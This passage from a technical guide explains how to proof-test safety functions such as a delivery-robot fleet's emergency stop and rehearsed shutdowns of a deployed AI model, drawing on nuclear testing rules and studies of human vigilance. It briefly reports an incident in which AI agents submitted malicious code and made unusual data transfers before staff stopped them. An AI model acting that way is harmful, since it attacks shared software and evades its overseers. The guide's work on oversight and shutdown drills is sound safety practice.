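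Recent evidence on people who check the work of AI supports the same conclusion. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received correct advice. Errors in half of the cases are far more than a supervisor of a good system would normally see, so the doctors had plenty of reason to stay alert.

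In the AI Security Institute's incident, however, people did catch the problem. A volunteer maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and institute staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes human vigilance as more important than technical barriers where agents are more capable. One incident can't support that as a general rule. The maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution, which invites suspicion, while an operator who has watched a robot behave well for a year has little reason to be suspicious.

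The owner should therefore test the people as part of the safety function. The British safety regulator, HSE, has separate guidance on the operator's part, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. If operators miss 16 per cent of real dangers, the remote stop can't have a PFD below 0.16, however good the brake is, and that is too high for even the lowest safety integrity level.

### How often to hold drills

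People forget skills they rarely use, and researchers have measured this most carefully for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which many trained people hardly ever perform. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to four groups that practised on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, they counted how many in each group performed excellent CPR.

| Interval between practice sessions | Staff with excellent CPR after a year |
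|---|---|
| One month | 58% |
| Three months | 26% |
| Six months | 21% |
| Twelve months | 15% |

Monthly practice clearly worked best, and the yearly refresher that many workplaces rely on worked worst. The sessions were short and took place at work, with immediate feedback. Chest compressions are a physical skill that requires an exact depth and rhythm, so the results may overstate how quickly someone forgets how to press a button.

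An operator's judgement about when to press the button may fade faster than the ability to press it. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator without their usual automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they had seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A drill in which a supervisor tells the operator to press the button would not test the operator's judgement.

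People can also lose a skill by working with AI that usually does the job for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the system, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall. If the robots' navigation software starts to highlight hazards on the operator's screen, the owner should also run drills with the highlighting switched off.

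A monthly drill for each operator is a reasonable starting point, and it needn't be expensive, because the robots need tests anyway. With a limit of 10,000 hours or two years between tests, the fleet has about 100 scheduled stops a year. If the control room has ten operators and each stop begins with an unannounced hazard on one operator's screen, each operator can get about ten drills a year, and pressing the stop button also proof-tests the brake.

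Shutting down an AI model involves several people, so the drill should include the telephone calls, the approvals and the deputies who stand in for absent colleagues. ICAEW recommends training staff by role, with scenarios they may meet in their daily work. The engineer who cuts the network connection and the manager who approves it therefore need different exercises, and occasionally a joint one. Most drills can use a test copy of the model, but some should use the live service, at an hour when few customers depend on it, because a test copy can't show whether staff still have access to the real one.

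## Learning from results and changing the interval

A single test covers one robot on one day. To judge whether the test interval is right, the owner has to combine several hundred results, so technicians must record them all in the same way. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) drew on a survey of safety equipment in operation and found inadequate reporting and no consistent procedures for updating failure rates or test intervals. Their *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and written mainly for oil and gas installations, set out a procedure for updating both. The latest edition (SINTEF, 2023) still covers both tasks.

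### What a test record should hold

| Entry | Example | What the owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Date due and date done | Due 3 March, done 19 March | How late the tests run |
| Versions | Robot software 4.12, console software 2.7 | Whether faults cluster in one release |
| Links covered | Button to brake, without the camera | Which faults the test could have revealed |
| Condition as found | On the first press, the brake closed 1.2 seconds late | Whether the stop would have worked in an emergency |
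| Response | Stopped in 3.4 metres, limit 2 metres | Whether the margin is shrinking |
| Fault and cause | Stiff brake, corroded pivot | Whether other robots may have the same fault |
| Condition as left | Stopped in 1.7 metres, test mode off | Whether the repair worked |

The condition in which equipment was found is the easiest entry to lose from a test record. If technicians oiled three of nine faulty brakes before testing them and those three then passed, the owner would calculate a failure rate a third too low. Late tests also affect the results. If each yearly test runs two months late and the next is due a year after it, the real interval is 14 months and the probability of failure on demand is a sixth higher than planned.

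The owner also needs a rule for which attempts count. NRC's *Periodic Testing of Diesel Generator Units Used as Onsite Electric Power Systems* (1977), a US guide for the emergency generators at nuclear plants, sets out a detailed one. Staff log every start attempt, including those in real emergencies, in enough detail for somebody else to decide whether it was a valid test. A success counts only if the generator takes at least half its rated load and runs for an hour. It is a failure if staff stop a test because of an alarm that pointed to eventual damage, or if they find enough water in a cylinder while preparing the engine to have made it fail. Operating errors and starts made while troubleshooting don't count. Setting the rule beforehand prevents anyone from deciding after a bad result that the test was invalid.

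### Tests that exist only on paper

Real measurements vary, so an auditor should be suspicious if every robot stopped in exactly 1.7 metres. Other signs of faked records are one technician logging forty tests in an hour and tests that always fall precisely on their due dates. The robots' own logs are the best check, because they can show that a robot was delivering groceries across town when it was supposedly being tested at the depot.

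A long run of perfect results can also be a warning. At 0.02 latent faults per robot per year and 70 per cent test coverage, three yearly rounds of tests on 200 robots should reveal about eight faults, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 4,400. For a single robot, however, three clean tests are normal.

The robots may have fewer faults than estimated, or the test may miss nearly all of them. To find out which, the auditor can ask the owner to disconnect the brake-release circuit on one robot inside the depot, without telling the technician. If that robot passes its next test, the clean record is very weak evidence that the robots work.

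### Updating the failure rate

Suppose the owner has tested every robot once a year for three years and found nine faults in 600 robot-years, a failure rate of 0.015 a year. The 95 per cent range is about 0.007 to 0.028. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding nine or more faults, and if it were at the top, there would be the same chance of finding nine or fewer. The handbook's 0.02 is well inside the range, so three years of testing haven't shown it to be wrong.

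Hauge and Lundteigen recommend comparing the number of faults with the number expected, here 12, instead of tracking the share of tests that fail. That share depends on the test interval. If the owner moved from yearly to quarterly tests, the share would drop from 1.5 per cent to under 0.4 per cent without any improvement in the brakes.

The rate of 0.015 is also correct only if the tests find every fault. If their coverage is 0.7, the nine faults are only 70 per cent of the total, and the true rate is nearer 0.021. The PFD increases by a much larger factor, from 0.0075 with perfect coverage to about 0.04 with 70 per cent coverage and a ten-year life, because the missed faults accumulate.

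Repeating the same test can't settle which figure is right. After three years, about four of the 200 robots would have a fault that the depot test can't reveal. Running the fuller test on a wet slope would find about three of them if the whole fleet were tested, but testing a sample of 20 robots would find none of the three about seven times in ten. Failures in real emergencies are also evidence, because a stop that fails a week after passing its test probably had a fault that the test missed.

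### Combining the results with the first estimate

Nine faults are enough to calculate a rate directly, but a fleet in its first year may have none, and nobody should conclude that its failure rate is zero. Hauge and Lundteigen use a Bayesian formula that starts from the original estimate and gives it less weight as results come in. The owner supplies the original rate λ and a more cautious rate λ_c, which is twice as high by default. The formula turns these into an imaginary record of γ faults in α robot-years:

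α = λ/(λ_c − λ)² and γ = αλ

With λ = 0.02 and λ_c = 0.04, the owner starts as if the fleet had already shown one fault in 50 robot-years. After x faults in t further robot-years, the updated rate is

(γ + x)/(α + t) = (1 + 9)/(50 + 600) ≈ 0.015

This is almost the same as the direct estimate because the 600 robot-years of results outweigh the 50 imaginary ones. If the first year had produced no faults in 200 robot-years, the formula would have given 0.004 instead of the direct estimate of zero.

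The earlier formula, T = 2 × PFD/λ, then gives the interval. The table assumes perfect test coverage.

| Failure rate used | Interval for a PFD of 0.01 | Interval for a PFD of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 0.020 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Updated estimate, 0.0154 | About 16 months | About 8 months |
| Top of the 95% range, 0.028 | About 8 months | About 4 months |

With 70 per cent coverage, no interval would meet either target, so the owner would need a better test. Even when coverage is good, Hauge and colleagues regard calculated reliability as a basis for comparing designs and following trends, not as the true value.

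### When the evidence justifies a new interval

An owner who adopted the 16-month interval would be reacting partly to chance. Hauge and Lundteigen's simpler rule allows doubling the interval only if the observed rate is less than half the original estimate and its whole 90 per cent range lies below that estimate. It requires halving the interval if the observed rate is more than twice the original estimate and the whole range lies above it. For the robots, the yearly interval would double after five or fewer faults in three years, halve after 25 or more, and stay the same after nine.

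A more flexible version uses the Bayesian estimate and a fixed set of intervals, including 9, 12, 18 and 24 months, with a maximum of 36 months. It rounds the calculated interval towards the existing one, so a result of 16 months leaves the existing 12-month interval unchanged. Seven faults would have been few enough to extend it to 18 months.

This version is easier to satisfy by luck, especially with little equipment. In Hauge and Lundteigen's example, 35 valves have one failure in three years, and the interval grows from 12 to 18 months. About 2.7 failures would be expected at the original rate, but one or none would still occur about a quarter of the time at that rate. For the robots, a fleet with the original rate would have seven or fewer faults 9 per cent of the time, and five or fewer only 2 per cent of the time.

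Rounding towards the existing interval is cautious when results are good, but not when they are bad. After 16 faults, the formula gives 9.2 months, but the procedure would leave the interval at 12. The robots' owner could instead round down in both cases, which would give 9 months after 16 faults and 12 months after nine.

### Nine faults with one cause

All these calculations treat the nine faults as separate events. Suppose the records show that a single software release caused all nine by breaking the stop on robots with an older modem. The owner then has one event to explain and no hardware faults in 600 robot-years, so the Bayesian estimate for the hardware drops to about 0.0015 a year. Software faults need to be counted per release instead. If releases were monthly, one out of 36 was bad, and the true share of bad releases could be anything from about one in 1,400 to one in seven.

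Testing each robot every six months would uncover such a fault sooner, but it wouldn't stop the next bad release from going out. To prevent that, the owner should run a change-triggered test before every release, on one robot with each type of modem. A test on one randomly chosen robot would have had a 95 per cent chance of missing this fault, because only nine of the 200 robots had the older modem. Hauge and Lundteigen give similar advice for hardware. They recommend finding and correcting the cause, instead of testing more often, when several instruments fail because of the same calibration error.

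An owner who wants a longer interval can abuse this reasoning by merging faults into one event or dismissing them as already fixed. Merging faults should require evidence that they share a cause, such as reproducing the failure on the old release and showing that it disappears on the corrected one. The merged event should also stay in the record as evidence about releases.

### Diesel generators and accelerated testing

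US nuclear regulators once tied the test interval to recent failures. Under the NRC's 1977 guide, staff counted the failures in a reactor's last 100 valid diesel generator tests and read the longest permitted interval from a schedule. The two right-hand columns add the chance of each result for generators that meet the guide's goal of 99 per cent reliability, and for those with the 94 per cent that plants were achieving.

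| Failures in the last 100 valid tests | Longest interval | Chance at 99% reliability | Chance at 94% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 days | 74% | 2% |
| 2 | 14 days | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 7 days | 6% | 9% |
| 4 or more | 3 days | 2% | 86% |

Even generators that met the goal would have faced extra tests about a quarter of the time. A plant with average generators would usually have had to test each one every three days, or about 120 times a year instead of 12.

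The extra tests also strained the engines because they used fast cold starts, in which an engine accelerates and takes on its load quickly without first being warmed or oiled. In *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983), NRC told reactor operators that it shared the industry's concern about possible damage. By July 1984, its staff had determined that these tests wear engines out prematurely, and in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), NRC asked plants how they would reduce fast cold starts. In 1985, NRC reported that the owner of the Fermi plant had attributed an engine failure there to poor lubrication during fast starts.

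Gustafson and Kotowski point out in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants* that these generators run for few hours but age through fast starts, rapid loading, short runs and long idle periods. A usage counter based on running hours would have missed this wear.

Under this schedule, failures could therefore lead to more tests, which wore the engine and caused more failures. NRC attributed the damage to the way the engines were started, so plants could also reduce it by warming and lubricating them first. Warming makes the test less realistic, because an emergency may come when the engine is cold, so some fast starts are still necessary. The robots' owner faces a similar choice between gentle stops, which spare the brake, and loaded stops on a wet hill, which reveal more.

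NRC first considered milder rules. Under one draft, described by NRC staff, a generator that had failed four times in 25 starts would be repaired and then have to pass seven tests in a row, spaced two to seven days apart. These extra tests had a clear end and were meant to check the repair. But seven passes are weak evidence that a repair worked, because a generator that still failed four times in 25 would pass all seven tests about 30 per cent of the time.

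NRC withdrew the 1977 guide in 1993. NRC's *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) then let plants drop the accelerated tests if they committed to a maintenance programme. Under the programme, plants would investigate and correct the root cause of each failure and set criteria for both reliability and time out of service. The model rules still required a test at least every 31 days. NRC's *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2026) invited comments in June on new draft guidance for these generators.

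This history suggests that when a robot's stop fails, the owner should first look for the cause, then test the repair a few extra times. The owner should shorten the regular interval only if the updated failure rate calls for it.

### Who may lengthen an interval

A notice in the Federal Register (2009) offered US nuclear plants more freedom to set their own test intervals by moving most time-based intervals out of their licence conditions and into a programme that each plant controls. The programme does not cover tests triggered by events or by the condition of equipment. The method comes from *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007), a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

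Nuclear plants normally lengthen a test interval one step at a time, for example from monthly to quarterly. Engineers calculate how much the change would raise the yearly risk of reactor core damage, which may increase by no more than one in a million for one change and one in 100,000 for all changes together. They then repeat the calculation with a failure rate three times as high. Unless they can justify attributing some failures to starting the equipment, they must assume that all failures developed while it was waiting, which gives the highest estimate of the risk from a longer interval.

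A panel then decides. Its members include the managers of engineering, maintenance and operations, a risk engineer, and specialists in the tests and the equipment. They also consider effects the calculation may miss, such as whether testing keeps the equipment working by spreading oil or cleaning electrical contacts. A robot's brake might seize more often if it closed only every two years, so the old failure rate would no longer apply.

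The plant can lengthen the same interval again only after three clean tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months. If a test fails after an extension, staff must assess whether the longer wait contributed. If it did, the panel must restore the previous interval. The clean tests are a weak safeguard by themselves. A robot with 0.1 latent faults a year, five times the original estimate, would still pass two yearly tests in a row 82 per cent of the time. The risk limits and the power to reverse the change provide more protection.

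Some plants have used this freedom much more than others. According to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*, more than 80 per cent of operating US reactors had adopted the programme by 2018, and the Byron plant alone had made 14 changes. The NRC had cited Byron for a violation over these changes, but then accepted that they did not need a further formal review. *Surveillance Frequency Control Program Implementing Insights*, by Li and Billings, reports that the Callaway plant had lengthened only two intervals by December 2017, more than six years after its approval.

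The incentives still mostly favour fewer tests. NEI's list of reasons to change an interval includes cost, staff time and simpler scheduling, as well as safety and less wear. Lengthening an interval saves money this year, while any accident it leads to may not happen for years. Each clean result also makes the next test look unnecessary.

An owner who looks for a year with few enough faults to justify a longer interval will probably find one. At the original rate of 0.02, the fleet would average four faults a year, but by chance about one year in 11 would have one or none. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such year is 62 per cent. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore require the calculation to use all results since the start, except where the equipment has changed.

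The robots' owner could let any technician request an earlier test but require approval from somebody outside operations before lengthening an interval. That person should see the full record and the calculation, and decide in advance what result would reverse the decision. The owner could sensibly start by lengthening the interval for half of the fleet, although comparing the two halves would take years. If the longer interval doubled the failure rate from 0.015 to 0.03 faults per robot per year, 100 robots would develop about six faults in two years instead of three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

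A company with one deployed model has far less data. If it rehearses a shutdown every quarter for three years without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one a year, so it has no statistical case for fewer rehearsals. Automatic diagnosis might eventually support longer intervals for some digital equipment, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has taken part in research on how nuclear plants could use it to justify longer intervals. In the robot, automatic diagnosis would help with the radio link but not with the brake.

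### Staggering the tests

Spreading the tests across the year finds shared faults sooner and helps the owner work out when a fault began. If robots tested up to 10 May pass and several tested after that date fail, the owner can look at what changed around 10 May. If the owner instead tests all 200 robots in one week each March and nine fail, the faults could have begun at any time since the previous March.

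For a robot with two independent stop channels, staggering the tests evenly instead of testing both channels together cuts the chance that both have failed by three-eighths, from λ²T²/3 to 5λ²T²/24, according to NEI. Shared faults usually matter more, so the owner should also vary who does the tests. If one technician checks both channels with the same faulty timer, staggering the dates won't reveal the error.

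After the first unexplained failure, the owner should look for the same fault in the other robots without waiting for their scheduled test dates. A random check may not be enough. If nine of the 200 robots have the fault and one has already failed, testing 20 others at random would find a second case only about 58 per cent of the time. The owner can use the version and parts lists to decide which robots to test first.

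Some faults appear only when units work at the same time. In a 1977 guide, the NRC told plants to test their generators separately in normal operation, but to start them together at least every ten years and after any modification that might have made them depend on each other. The robots' test with many simultaneous requests should likewise be run after changes to the control room's software, as well as when the fleet grows.

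### Questions for an outside auditor

The auditor should choose which robots and dates to examine, since an owner who picks the sample can pick the good records.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the schedule include every place where the system runs? | Network or billing records of live systems, compared with the list of safety functions |
| Did the recorded tests happen? | The robots' own logs and positions at the recorded times |
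| Would the test have revealed a fault? | The result of a test with a deliberately disconnected part |
| What did technicians find before they repaired anything? | First-attempt results, compared with repair orders and purchases of spare parts |
| Which failures did the owner leave out or merge? | The log of all attempts, the dated rule for valid tests, and proof of any shared cause |
| Where does the failure rate come from? | The number of faults, the robot-years and the coverage estimate behind it |
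| Did every change get its own test? | The release history, set against test dates and versions |
| Can the function handle many demands at once? | The largest simultaneous test, compared with the present size of the fleet |
| Who approved the last longer interval, and what would reverse it? | The signed calculation, all results since the start, and the written condition for going back |
| What happens when a test is overdue? | The list of overdue robots, compared with the record of which ones went out that day |
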